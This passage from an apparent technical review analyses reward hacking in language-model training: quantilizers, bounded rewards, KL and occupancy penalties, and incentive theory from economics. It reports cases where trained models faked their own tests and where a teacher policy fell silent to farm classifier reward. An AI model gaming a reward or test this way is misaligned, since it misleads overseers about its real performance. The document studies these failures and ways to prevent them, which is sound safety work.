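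Quantilization makes no answer more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference, so the average harm that the proxy fails to measure is at most 1/q times what it is under the reference. With q at 0.01, a disaster that the reference causes once in a million tries happens at most once in 10,000. This bound requires no assumptions about the tail of the errors or about how error and quality are related.

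In the power-law example, this quantilizer draws only from scores above 4.6 and raises the average score by 5.5, at a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The probability of a score above 1,000 rises from one in a billion to one in 10 million. The policy in the KL theorem produces such scores 1 percent of the time, with a much smaller KL divergence.

*When to use quantilization* states that quantilizers give the best lower bound on true value when the proxy's only mistakes are hidden costs. Suppose the designer knows only that these costs average c on the reference policy's answers. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the answers whose probability rose the most, by a factor of N. The guaranteed true utility is then the average proxy reward minus c · N. For a given N, drawing only from the top 1/N of answers, as a quantilizer does, gives the highest average proxy reward.

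The N that gives the best guarantee depends on c, the average hidden cost. If proxy scores follow the x⁻³ power law and c is 0.01, the best N is about 350. The average proxy reward is then 10.6 and the cost at most 3.5, so true utility is at least 7.1. But if the entire score is error, as when every answer has zero true utility, c is 1.5 and the best N is 1, which means not optimizing at all.

*Explained simply quantilizers* notes that designers can choose q to suit their tolerance for risk. This requires some idea of how large the hidden costs are, which they can't easily measure. A poor choice can do real damage. In the earlier case, the reference gives an overrated bad answer once in 1,000 tries. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 gives that answer 10 percent of the time, a hundredfold increase and the most the guarantee allows. With q at 0.001, it gives that answer every time.

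Reward models are often least reliable on the answers they score highest. *Why don't quantilizers also cut off the upper end* explains that discarding these answers as well can give a better guarantee if the proxy's accuracy falls quickly enough toward the top. Ordinary quantilizers keep them because their guarantee doesn't rely on any assumption about which answers cause hidden harm.

Best-of-n, which developers already have, is close to a quantilizer. It never makes an answer more than n times as likely as it is under the underlying model, so best-of-100 has the same limit on hidden harm as a quantilizer with q at 0.01. Within that limit, best-of-n favors the highest scores, whereas a quantilizer treats the top 1 percent alike.

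### Limiting what a score can earn

Developers can also change the reward instead of the divergence. As noted earlier, an upper limit on rewards ensures that an optimal policy exists under the KL penalty. It also limits how much a policy can gain at a small divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the average reward can rise by at most √(KL/2). At 0.0003 nats, where the policy in the power-law example gained 15, the gain could be at most about 0.012.

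*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of reshaping rewards and recommends a bounded reward that rises quickly at first, then levels off. Its method, Preference as Reward, subtracts a reference answer's score from the score of the policy's answer and passes the difference through an S-shaped function. The result is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer to the reference. A difference of 0 gives a reward of 0.50, a difference of 2 gives 0.88, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98, while raising the difference from 4 to 1,000 adds only 0.02.

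The team trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and a small KL penalty (β = 0.005) for one pass over about 33,000 examples. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, then compared the trained model's answers with those of the starting model on a public set of prompts. The win rates below are adjusted for answer length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0 |
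| Original score | 0.1 |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0 |
| Average of several reward models' parameters | 60.7 |
| Score rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0 |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8 |

The clipped score is bounded at any given moment, yet it failed completely. A likely reason is that its bounds depend on the running mean, so they rise with the policy's scores. By contrast, lowering a fixed ceiling improved the win rate, as did raising β from 0.01 to 0.1.

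When the team extended training to a second pass, win rates fell for the rescaled score and the averaged reward models but held steady for Preference as Reward. This stability makes it easier for developers to choose a stopping point, because many checkpoints are nearly as good as the best one. But Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does little to improve the best checkpoint. The 0.1 percent in the table comes from an unshaped run that continued well past its peak. As with χPO, the clearest benefit is a wider margin for error in tuning and stopping.

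Part of that benefit comes from stabilizing PPO's critic, a second network trained to predict future reward, rather than from limiting the tail of the reward error. Very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. Shaping helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. With GRPO and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the original reward won about 84 percent of the time and the shaped reward about 81 percent. With GRPO and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, win rates fell during training under both rewards, but they fell less with shaping. The team's stability theorem adds little to this evidence because its bound is loose. It limits the variance of the critic's target to 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount on later rewards, and this limit is one million at the team's setting of 0.999.

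A bounded reward can still be wrong. Answers compared with the same reference answer keep their order under the S-shaped function, so best-of-n and a quantilizer would make the same choices as before. Kwa and colleagues proved that selecting answers above a high enough threshold also fails under heavy-tailed errors, and the equivalent threshold on the bounded scores selects the same answers. Training, however, depends on the size of the reward, so flattening the top of the curve weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores, though not the incentive to pursue an overrated answer on the steep part.

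### When extreme rewards are real

Clipping the reward discards information that sometimes matters. Kwa's team points out that a trading agent whose rewards have fixed limits has no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

For example, suppose one strategy earns $1 every day. Another earns $2 on 99 days out of 100 and loses $1,000 on the remaining day, so it loses about $8 a day on average. If daily rewards are clipped to between −10 and 10, the second strategy appears to earn $1.88 a day, and training would prefer it even though it loses money over time. The clipped reward has light tails, but its errors are largest on the worst outcomes.

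This objection is weaker in ordinary RLHF. The top of a reward model's scale separates, say, a 98 percent from a 99.9 percent chance that a person would prefer an answer, and that difference rarely matters. Fu's team also found that the reward model's estimates stopped tracking actual win rates above about 0.8, so bounding very high scores would lose little information.

For an agent with real financial stakes, capping gains but not losses would be safer than clipping both. In the example, the second strategy would still show an average loss of 8 a day. An upper limit is also enough to rule out the infinite rewards in the KL theorem. But the agent would still have no reason to prefer a real profit of 1,000 to one of 10, so the designer would give up some of the best outcomes to avoid rewarding false profits.

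## When the reference model or the length of the task weakens the penalty

Even if every reward is bounded, the KL penalty can fail when the reference policy occasionally does something harmful that scores well. KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a behavior becomes, so a few nats are enough to make an occasional harmful behavior frequent.

### The cost of making a rare behavior certain

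Suppose the reference policy shows some behavior in a fraction q of its attempts at a task. We can build a policy that always shows it by keeping only those attempts and scaling their probabilities up to add to 1. Each attempt we keep becomes 1/q times as likely, so every logarithm in the KL formula equals ln(1/q), and so does the average:

KL = ln(1/q)

No policy that always shows the behavior can have a lower divergence, because changing the relative probabilities of the remaining attempts would increase it.

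| How often the reference does it | KL to do it 10% of the time | KL to do it half the time | KL to do it always |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.14 | 1.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.8 | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.06 | 6.2 | 13.8 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1.75 | 9.7 | 20.7 |

If the reference model produces an exploit once in a thousand samples, a policy can produce it every time with a KL divergence of 6.9 nats from the reference. This is within the 10-nat target that Ziegler's team used in some experiments. The penalty gives real protection only against behavior that the reference model almost never produces.

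Removing examples of an exploit from the reference model's training data helps less than one might expect. If developers remove 999 of every 1,000 examples, the exploit's frequency falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, but the KL penalty for using it every time only doubles. By contrast, the chi-squared divergence would rise from 999 to 999,999.

Testing the reference model doesn't give much assurance either. If an exploit never appears in 3,000 attempts, we can be about 95 percent confident that its frequency is below one in a thousand, which means that always using it would require a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats. To be equally confident that the required divergence is at least 20 nats, we would need about 1.5 billion attempts.

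### Why longer tasks make it worse

The KL divergence from making a behavior permanent depends on how often the reference model already does it per task, not on how many steps the task has. Models in Zhao and colleagues' coding experiments learned to fake their tests. If the reference model decides to do this in one task out of a thousand, a policy that always does it has a KL divergence of 6.9 nats, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand. If the reference had to make a fresh one-in-a-thousand choice at each step, a hundred such choices would add up to 691 nats. But a model's later actions usually follow from its earlier ones, so most of the divergence comes at the start.

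The benefit of an exploit, by contrast, can grow with every step. Suppose an exploit that the reference model uses once in a thousand tasks earns 0.01 more proxy reward per step than honest work, and β is 0.1. By the tilting formula, the optimal policy uses the exploit 0.3 percent of the time in 10-step tasks, 13 percent of the time in 50-step tasks and 96 percent of the time in 100-step tasks. The same β that works well on short tasks can therefore fail on long ones. This doesn't happen if the policy receives a single score at the end that doesn't depend on the task's length.

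Limits on the average divergence per token can also be too weak when the task is long. Even a limit of 0.01 nats per token allows 100 nats over 10,000 tokens, which is enough for the policy to always do something the reference model does about once in 10⁴³ tries.

### When the reference imitates someone trustworthy

The reference model is usually trained to imitate people, but imitating people who never misbehave doesn't guarantee a reference that deters bad actions. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that the KL penalty for a bad action can be small even if the people being imitated would never take it.

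Part of the problem is the direction of the KL divergence. Training an imitator minimizes the divergence of people's behavior from the imitator's. This heavily penalizes giving too little probability to things people do, but hardly penalizes giving some to things they never do. If an imitator gives a probability of 0.001 to an action that people never take, this adds only 0.001 nats to the divergence its training minimizes. A policy that always takes this action then has a divergence of 6.9 nats from the imitator, although its divergence from people's behavior is infinite.

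A good imitator has to leave some probability on such actions, because it is uncertain what people would do in an unfamiliar situation. The main theorem in the paper concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which starts with some weight on every computable hypothesis about how the people choose their actions, and more weight on hypotheses with shorter programs. Once something unprecedented happens, for any level of expected proxy reward below the maximum, there is a policy that exceeds this level and whose divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed limit. The limit depends on the length of a program that describes the reward, the new event and the target level, but not on the length of the task, the amount of training data or how safely the people behaved.

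To prove this, Cohen's team pairs each hypothesis about the people with a twin that predicts the same actions until the new event happens, then predicts that the people will pursue the proxy reward. If describing this change takes Δ extra bits, the twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since the event has never happened, both have predicted the data equally well, and no amount of data could have changed their relative weights. The imitator must therefore assign a probability of at least 2^(−Δ) to the people pursuing the proxy reward after the event. By the formula for the KL divergence needed to make a rare behavior certain, a policy can make this behavior certain with a divergence of at most Δ · ln 2 nats, or 0.69 nats per bit.

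More training data helps only by making simple events less likely to be new. This effect is extremely weak, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that the KL divergence stays fixed as the data and the task grow, but not that it is small. A description of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, would allow a divergence of up to 693 nats, far above the KL budgets language model developers have used. The ideal imitator is also impossible to compute, so whether the argument applies to real models is an empirical question.

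### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model that had not yet been fine-tuned by reinforcement learning. Mixtral wrote both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. The researchers then trained a policy to write the teacher's lines, using Mixtral as the reference model, and rewarded the policy when a small classifier judged the student's replies to be positive in tone.

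An ordinary penalty was hard to tune. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. The team instead designed a network that could not exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, and trained policies with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5, which was a reliable source of reward. Most of the divergence came from the first few silent turns. After those, Mixtral also gave continued silence a high probability, so staying silent added very little divergence. The policy also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more turns and so more reward. With 10 nats, the policy could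 not make silence certain, but it used almost the whole KL budget to make silence more likely.

GPT-3.5 Turbo then compared pairs of transcripts. It preferred the 10-nat policy's teacher to Mixtral's 15 percent of the time, and the 20-nat policy's teacher to Mixtral's 11 percent of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget, which meant fewer nats per token, did not reduce the share of empty replies, and at 20 nats that share rose. The team concludes that developers should track the total divergence instead of the divergence per token.

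The experiment supports the claim that a policy can switch an imitator into a simple pattern while incurring only a small KL penalty. The evidence that the people it imitates would not act this way is less direct. With a KL budget of 10 nats, a policy can be certain to show a behavior only if the reference model shows it in at least one of about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that teachers in the training data ignore their students that often, but they did not count how often it happens, and even the 10-nat policy was not always silent. The experiment also doesn't test the claim that high-reward strategies tend to be simple, since silence would be a simple pattern whatever the reward.

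### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen's team proposes keeping KL divergence but using a different reference, a cautious imitator from earlier work by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda. KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference model.

The cautious imitator keeps a set of hypotheses that are still plausible given the data and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose two hypotheses remain. One gives three possible actions probabilities of 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and the other gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cautious imitator uses 0.6, 0.3 and 0. These add up to 0.9, and with the remaining probability of 0.1 the imitator asks a person what to do.

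If the correct hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never assigns an action a higher probability than the people do. Any policy within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the people, so it can't do anything they would never do. The designers can make the chance of losing the correct hypothesis as small as they like, but only by having the imitator keep more hypotheses, which then disagree more often and make it ask for help more often.

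These requests are the main practical drawback. Cohen and his earlier coauthors proved that the sum of the cubes of the request probabilities is finite, so requests become rare in the long run. But the probability could still fall as slowly as one over the square root of the number of steps, which would mean about 2,000 requests in the first million steps. The method could also limit a very capable system, because it rules out good actions that no person would have thought of.

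A larger obstacle is that the team did not know how to compute the cautious imitator for a real language model. An ensemble of models could replace the set of hypotheses, but the guarantee would then hold only if the ensemble included a model that was right about the people being imitated. The team would not endorse using an ensemble where mistakes could be catastrophic unless there was a strong argument that it covered all the important possibilities.

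### Small changes in action, large changes in outcome

In a task with many steps, an agent's actions affect which situations it meets later. A policy can therefore resemble the reference at each step and still end up in very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024, revised 2025) proposes measuring how much policies differ in the situations they reach as well as in the actions they take there.

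They use a policy's occupancy measure, which is the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with less weight on later steps:

occupancy(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵗ · P(state s and action a at step t)

The sum is over the steps t = 0, 1, 2, …, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. A policy's average reward is the reward averaged over its occupancy measure.

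For example, suppose an agent starts in a good state, and at each step the reference policy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking an action that puts it in a bad state permanently. A new policy doubles this chance. With γ = 0.999, the share of time in the bad state rises from 50 to 67 percent. The divergence between the two policies' actions, averaged over the task, is only about 0.0001 nats, while the divergence between their occupancy measures is 0.06 nats.

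Laidlaw and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that penalties on actions alone can't guarantee an improvement. For almost any such penalty, there is a task in which some policy improves the penalized score but has lower true utility than the reference policy. This holds for both KL and chi-squared divergence, no matter how strongly the proxy correlates with true utility on the reference policy's behavior, as long as the correlation isn't perfect.

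The proof chooses the penalty first and then makes the task long enough that the penalty fails. The penalty averages the divergence over steps, so a change that matters over the whole task barely raises it. Comparing the average reward with the total divergence would avoid this failure. In the example, the total is about 0.13 nats, and the total can never be smaller than the KL divergence between occupancy measures. This is another reason to count total nats, as Cohen's team advises.

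The two kinds of divergence are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt. Its state is the text so far, and only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text, so the actions fully determine the state. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two divergences to differ as developers train language models over many turns of conversation or with tools.

### A lower bound on true utility

The team also proves a guarantee for chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Let r be the correlation between proxy reward U and true utility V over the states and actions of the reference policy, and let σ_U and σ_V be their standard deviations there. For any policy that visits only states and actions that the reference sometimes visits,

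gain in V / σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ gain in U / σ_U − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) ]

To see why, we can scale both U and V to have a standard deviation of 1. The part of the proxy that true utility doesn't explain, U − r·V, then has a variance of 1 − r² under the reference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality from the previous section, its average can rise by at most √((1 − r²) · χ²). Any further gain in the proxy must come from an increase in V.

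With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 standard deviations guarantees a gain of at least 0.38 standard deviations in true utility. With a correlation of 0.5, the same proxy gain guarantees only 0.07. Designers usually have to guess the correlation, since they can't measure true utility. The bound also doesn't guarantee that a better policy exists. For every correlation below 1, there is a task in which some policies improve both the proxy and true utility, but the bound never guarantees a gain above zero.

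### Results in simulators and a chatbot

Laidlaw and colleagues tested occupancy penalties in four simulated tasks, each with a proxy that leaves out something important:

- In traffic control, the proxy is the average speed of all cars, while the designers want short commutes. Without a penalty, a car on an on-ramp stops forever so that traffic on the highway can flow freely.
- In pandemic control, the proxy ignores the political cost of lockdowns.
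- In glucose control for diabetes patients, the proxy favors saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- In a small grid world, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered.

Occupancy measures in such tasks are too complex to calculate directly, so the team trained a second network, called a discriminator, to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the reference's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of the ratio between the two occupancy measures.

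The team also trained a 1.4-billion-parameter chatbot against a 70-million-parameter reward model and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward. For each penalty, the table gives the median true utility (gold reward for the chatbot) over five runs with the best coefficient.

| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
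| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

In glucose control, the usual KL penalty prevented disastrous outcomes but left patients no better off than the reference policy did. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can look very similar to the reference while the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Penalizing differences in occupancy fixed most of this problem, and the choice between KL and chi-squared hardly mattered. In the grid world, most of the gain came from using chi-squared rather than from penalizing occupancy.

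The ordinary KL penalty improved the chatbot. The KL and chi-squared medians differ by 0.13, less than the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, so they are weak evidence that chi-squared is better. But chi-squared was more dependable. When GPT-4o mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference's, the five chi-squared runs won 52 to 54 percent of the time, while the KL runs ranged from 12 to 54 percent because one of them overoptimized badly. Chi-squared also beat the reference over a hundredfold range of coefficients, while KL did so at only two neighboring settings, about a factor of three apart.

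These comparisons somewhat overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the team chose each coefficient using the true utility or gold reward. Designers normally can't observe true utility.

### Preparing for the worst proxy error

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, turn the lower bound into a worst-case problem. They consider every possible true utility that has a given correlation r with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable one. With U and V again scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and g as the gain in proxy reward, the worst-case gain in true utility is

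r · g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ² − g² )

A proxy gain of g requires a chi-squared divergence of at least g², so this formula penalizes only the divergence beyond that minimum. With a correlation of 0.8, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.9, it guarantees a true utility gain of 0.46, while the earlier bound guarantees 0.38.

On the same five tasks, the team compared its method with the chi-squared occupancy penalty from Laidlaw's team. The worst-case scores below are in standard deviations under the reference policy. They exclude states that the discriminator flagged as new to that policy.

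| Task | True utility: reference | True utility: Laidlaw | True utility: Liu | Worst case: Laidlaw | Worst case: Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Grid world | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Chatbot | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

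Liu's method has much better worst-case scores than the older method on four of the five tasks, as expected, since it optimizes the worst case. On true utility or gold reward, it does better in pandemic and glucose control and worse in the other three tasks. Its practical advantage is that developers can choose its settings by the worst-case score, without knowing true utility.

Part of the improvement came from training the discriminator longer. Liu and colleagues found that the original discriminator learned too little between policy updates, so policies still visited states the reference never reached. With more training, the older method's worst case in glucose control improved from −27.5 to −8.8, but the run took 37 hours instead of 7. Even then, the discriminator detected no unfamiliar states in the glucose or pandemic tasks, and they suspect it missed some rare ones.

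That weakness could matter more for language-model agents, which neither study tested on long tasks. An agent that browses websites or edits a large codebase will rarely encounter exactly the same state twice. The discriminator would have to distinguish harmless variations from unfamiliar states among the new ones, and a policy could exploit the discriminator's mistakes as it exploits a reward model's.

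## What this means for the economists' advice to weaken incentives

Employers often can't measure what they want from workers, so they pay based on a proxy. Economists recommend weakening the incentive when workers can game the proxy or when it leaves out something important. Raising the KL coefficient β also weakens an incentive, so the results on the KL penalty help show when this advice works.

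### Why employers pay fixed wages

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer has good measures of output. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right. The harder it is to measure the other tasks that compete for a worker's attention, the weaker the case for rewarding the task that is easy to measure.

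An older theory explained weak incentives by risk. Output depends partly on luck, so performance pay makes income uncertain, and most workers want compensation for that. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) gives the best bonus rate in the standard model as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where r is the worker's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance due to luck, and c″ is how fast the marginal cost of effort rises. This reason doesn't apply to a language model in training, because training maximizes average reward. That amounts to setting r to zero, which gives a full-strength bonus rate of 1. For language models, the case for weak incentives has to come from flaws in the measure.

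Suppose each extra hour that a teacher spends on test practice takes k hours away from creative work. If an hour of practice is worth B₁ and an hour of creative work is worth B₂, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, leaving out risk, gives this pay rate for practice:

best rate = B₁ − k · B₂

With B₁ and B₂ both 1 and k at 0.5, the best rate is half of what practice is worth. At the same k, the best rate is negative if creative work is more than twice as valuable as practice. A teacher who could lower test scores without effort would do so to earn more under a negative rate, so the school should then pay nothing for scores.

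In an extreme case, any bonus does harm. Suppose a homeowner wants a contractor to finish on time and work carefully, but can easily measure only the finish time. Careless work is worth nothing to the homeowner. For a fixed wage, the contractor will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed means that every minute spent on care costs the contractor money, so care falls to zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract of this type is a fixed wage, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

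George Baker reached a related conclusion in 1992 about measures that reflect the employer's goal better in some situations than in others. Workers concentrate their effort where it raises the measure most, so the employer does best with weaker incentives. Gibbons gives the example of Sears, which paid its car mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorized. The mechanics talked customers into unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. But strong incentives can work well when the measure is good. Gibbons also describes a car windshield installation company where output rose after it switched from salaries to payment per piece.

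### A small model of a distorted measure

Gibbons presents a simple version of a model that Baker published in 2002. A worker chooses how much effort to put into each of several activities, given by a vector a. This effort costs the worker |a|²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The measure is m·a and the true value is v·a, where m and v list how much a unit of each activity adds to the measure and to true value. Pay rises by s, the incentive strength, for each unit of the measure.

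The worker maximizes s · (m·a) − |a|²/2, and the solution is a = s·m. The direction of the effort therefore depends only on the measure, while s determines the amount. The total gain is the true value minus the cost of the effort:

gain = s · (v·m) − s²|m|²/2

Wages don't appear because they only move money from the employer to the worker. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best strength:

s = v·m / |m|²

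The gain is then (v·m)² / (2|m|²). If the employer could reward true value directly, the worker would choose a = v, for a gain of |v|²/2. Dividing the first gain by the second gives cos²θ, where θ is the angle between v and m. When θ is 60 degrees, the best incentive achieves 25 percent of the ideal gain.

The table shows the gain as a percentage of the ideal when v and m both have length 1.

| Angle between v and m | Best strength | Gain at best strength | Gain at s = 0.5 | Gain at s = 1 |
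|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 30° | 0.87 | 75% | 62% | 73% |
| 60° | 0.50 | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| 80° | 0.17 | 3% | −8% | −65% |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0% | −25% | −100% |

Weakening the incentive prevents large losses when the measure is poor, but it recovers little of the ideal gain. When the measure is 60 degrees from the true goal, reducing the incentive's strength from 1 to 0.5 raises the gain from 0 to 25 percent of the ideal. Improving the measure to 30 degrees would raise it to 73 percent with the strength still at 1.

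The best strength also depends on what is wrong with the measure. Suppose v is (1, 1.73) and m is (1, 0), so the measure leaves out a valuable activity. The angle between them is 60 degrees and the best strength is 1, the full value of the measured activity. If we swap the two vectors, the measure rewards a useless activity instead. The angle is still 60 degrees, but the best strength is 0.25. In this model, an omission alone is no reason for weak incentives, because effort on one activity doesn't make the others harder. An omission does become a reason when activities compete for the worker's time, as they do for Holmstrom and Milgrom's teachers.

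According to Gibbons, Baker used the model to make the point that even when a measure correlates well with true value, rewarding it can encourage the wrong actions. A division's earnings and its company's stock price may rise and fall together because both follow the business cycle, but a manager whose pay depends on earnings will still neglect the long term. A reward model's agreement with human labelers on ordinary answers is a similar correlation.

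### The KL coefficient as a pay rate

Dividing the penalized score, E[U] − β · KL, by β doesn't change which policy is best, so training with the KL penalty also maximizes

E[U]/β − KL

The KL-regularized objective has the same form as the worker's problem, with 1/β as the incentive strength s and KL divergence as the cost of effort. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the incentive strength from 10 to 5.

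In one case the two problems are mathematically identical. Suppose each answer has several numerical features, which are independent and normally distributed with variance 1 under the reference policy. Let the proxy reward U be a weighted sum of the features with weights m, and the true utility V a weighted sum with weights v. Exponential tilting with strength s then shifts the average features by s·m, at a KL divergence of s²|m|²/2 nats. The shift corresponds to the worker's effort in the economists' model, and the KL divergence corresponds to the cost of that effort.

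This correspondence is an inference from the two formulas, not a result from the economics literature, and the two cases differ in an important way. A worker's effort is a real burden that must be weighed against what it produces, whereas KL divergence is a penalty only inside the training objective. If the designers care only about true utility, their gain is s · (v·m), which rises with s whenever v·m is positive. They would then want β as close to zero as possible, as in the earlier Gaussian example, and the advice to weaken the incentive would be wrong.

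The advice applies if moving away from the reference does real harm, for instance by making the text less fluent. Suppose each nat of divergence lowers true utility by h. The best strength is then v·m / (h|m|²), and the best achievable share of the ideal gain is still cos²θ. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, as before, the net gain is

d · ( √2 · |v| · cos θ − h · d )

This has the same form as the curve d · (A − B·d) that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling. The economists' model produces a similar rise and fall, but it doesn't explain the fall that Gao and colleagues saw, because the harm per nat is an assumption of the model. The curve they fitted to reinforcement learning has a different shape.

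### Choosing the strength and changing the direction

In the small model, changing s changes how far the worker goes but not the direction. Similarly, Gao's team found that a larger β acted like stopping training earlier and didn't raise the gold reward at a given divergence. The economists' advice fits this result, since weakening incentives, like raising β, can stop optimization at a good point on its path but can't improve the path.

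The employer can't find that point from the measure alone, because the best strength depends on v·m, while the worker's effort and measured output depend only on s and m. A strength of 0.5 is ideal if the angle is 60 degrees and worse than no incentive if it is 80 degrees, but the employer would see the same behavior and measured output either way. The employer needs a second measure to tell the two cases apart, just as developers need one to find the peak of the gold reward.

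How the employer uses the second measure also matters. Baker's 2002 paper discusses schools that give standardized tests but don't use the scores to motivate teachers. If pay depended on the scores, teachers would teach to the test, and the scores would become less informative. Similarly, a judge is gamed much less when developers use it only to choose β or a checkpoint than when it supplies the reward.

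An employer has to change what pay depends on to do better than moderation allows. Gibbons gives the example of Lincoln Electric, a manufacturer that pays workers by the piece but bases about half of their total pay on a supervisor's judgment of qualities such as cooperation and innovation. In the model, including the supervisor's judgment changes the direction of m.

Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, use Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to choose such a direction for AI benchmarks. The worker in their version is an AI lab, which invests in whatever raises its benchmark score, and the benchmark's designer decides how much each test item counts. For a single item, the best weight is

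w · x / (x + r · n)

where w is the item's value to society, x is how easily the lab can improve on it, n is the variance of the noise in the score, and r is the lab's aversion to risk. With x at 1 and r · n at 0.5, the item should count for two-thirds of its value. If r is zero, it should count in full. The model assumes that the benchmark covers everything society values, so only noise can justify a weaker incentive.

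Haupt and colleagues then audited a widely used set of test items. They based value on a survey of 1,500 workers about the tasks they would like AI to automate or help with. They acknowledge that this standard leaves out consumers and safety, among other things. Few items tested the activities that workers most wanted improved. Supervised fine-tuning was the cheapest way to improve on half of the items, while further pretraining was cheapest for only 14 percent. Counting every item equally would therefore steer labs toward skills that fine-tuning can teach.

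Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the others to another worker, with weak ones. Developers do something similar when they drop the KL penalty for mathematics problems that a program can check but keep it for open-ended conversation. The comparison is imperfect because a single network is trained on both kinds of task, so behavior it learns under strong incentives could carry over to conversation.

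When performance is hard to measure, employers can also restrict what workers may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why a bureaucrat on a fixed wage has less freedom to pursue personal business at work than a salesperson on commission. In the coding experiments by Zhao's team, stopping the model from writing its own test function would have removed the exploit without weakening the reward for correct code.

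### When a weak incentive has a large effect

In the small model, halving the incentive's strength halves the worker's effort and cuts the cost of that effort to a quarter. A weak enough incentive therefore causes only a small distortion, so weakening the incentive is a safe response when the measure is doubtful.

The premise that a weak enough incentive reliably has little effect fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues' theorem implies that at any incentive strength above zero, some policies can earn enough proxy reward to outweigh the KL penalty without improving true utility, although training may not find them.

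Economists have good reason to assume that this doesn't happen with ordinary work. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, each extra unit of effort is harder for the worker than the last, and measured output rises no faster than effort. Luck also affects the measure, but it follows a normal distribution that the worker can't change. A salesperson can't sell a million times as much by trying slightly harder. A language model's policy, by contrast, can shift toward rarer outputs with higher scores and, as in the earlier power-law example, get the same average gain at a much smaller KL divergence.

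The economists' assumption holds less well for some kinds of cheating. Changing one entry in a sales record takes about the same effort whether it adds a hundred dollars or a million, so even a very low commission rate on recorded sales could make the larger fraud worthwhile. Employers usually have other protections, such as audits and the threat of prosecution, which the small model leaves out.

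Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor example shows that a tiny incentive can also have a large effect without extreme scores. The contractor abandons careful work for even the smallest bonus for speed, because speed and care draw on the same effort. The damage is limited to the value of the job, whereas heavy-tailed errors can raise the proxy reward without limit. In both cases, weakening the incentive doesn't solve the problem, but removing it does.

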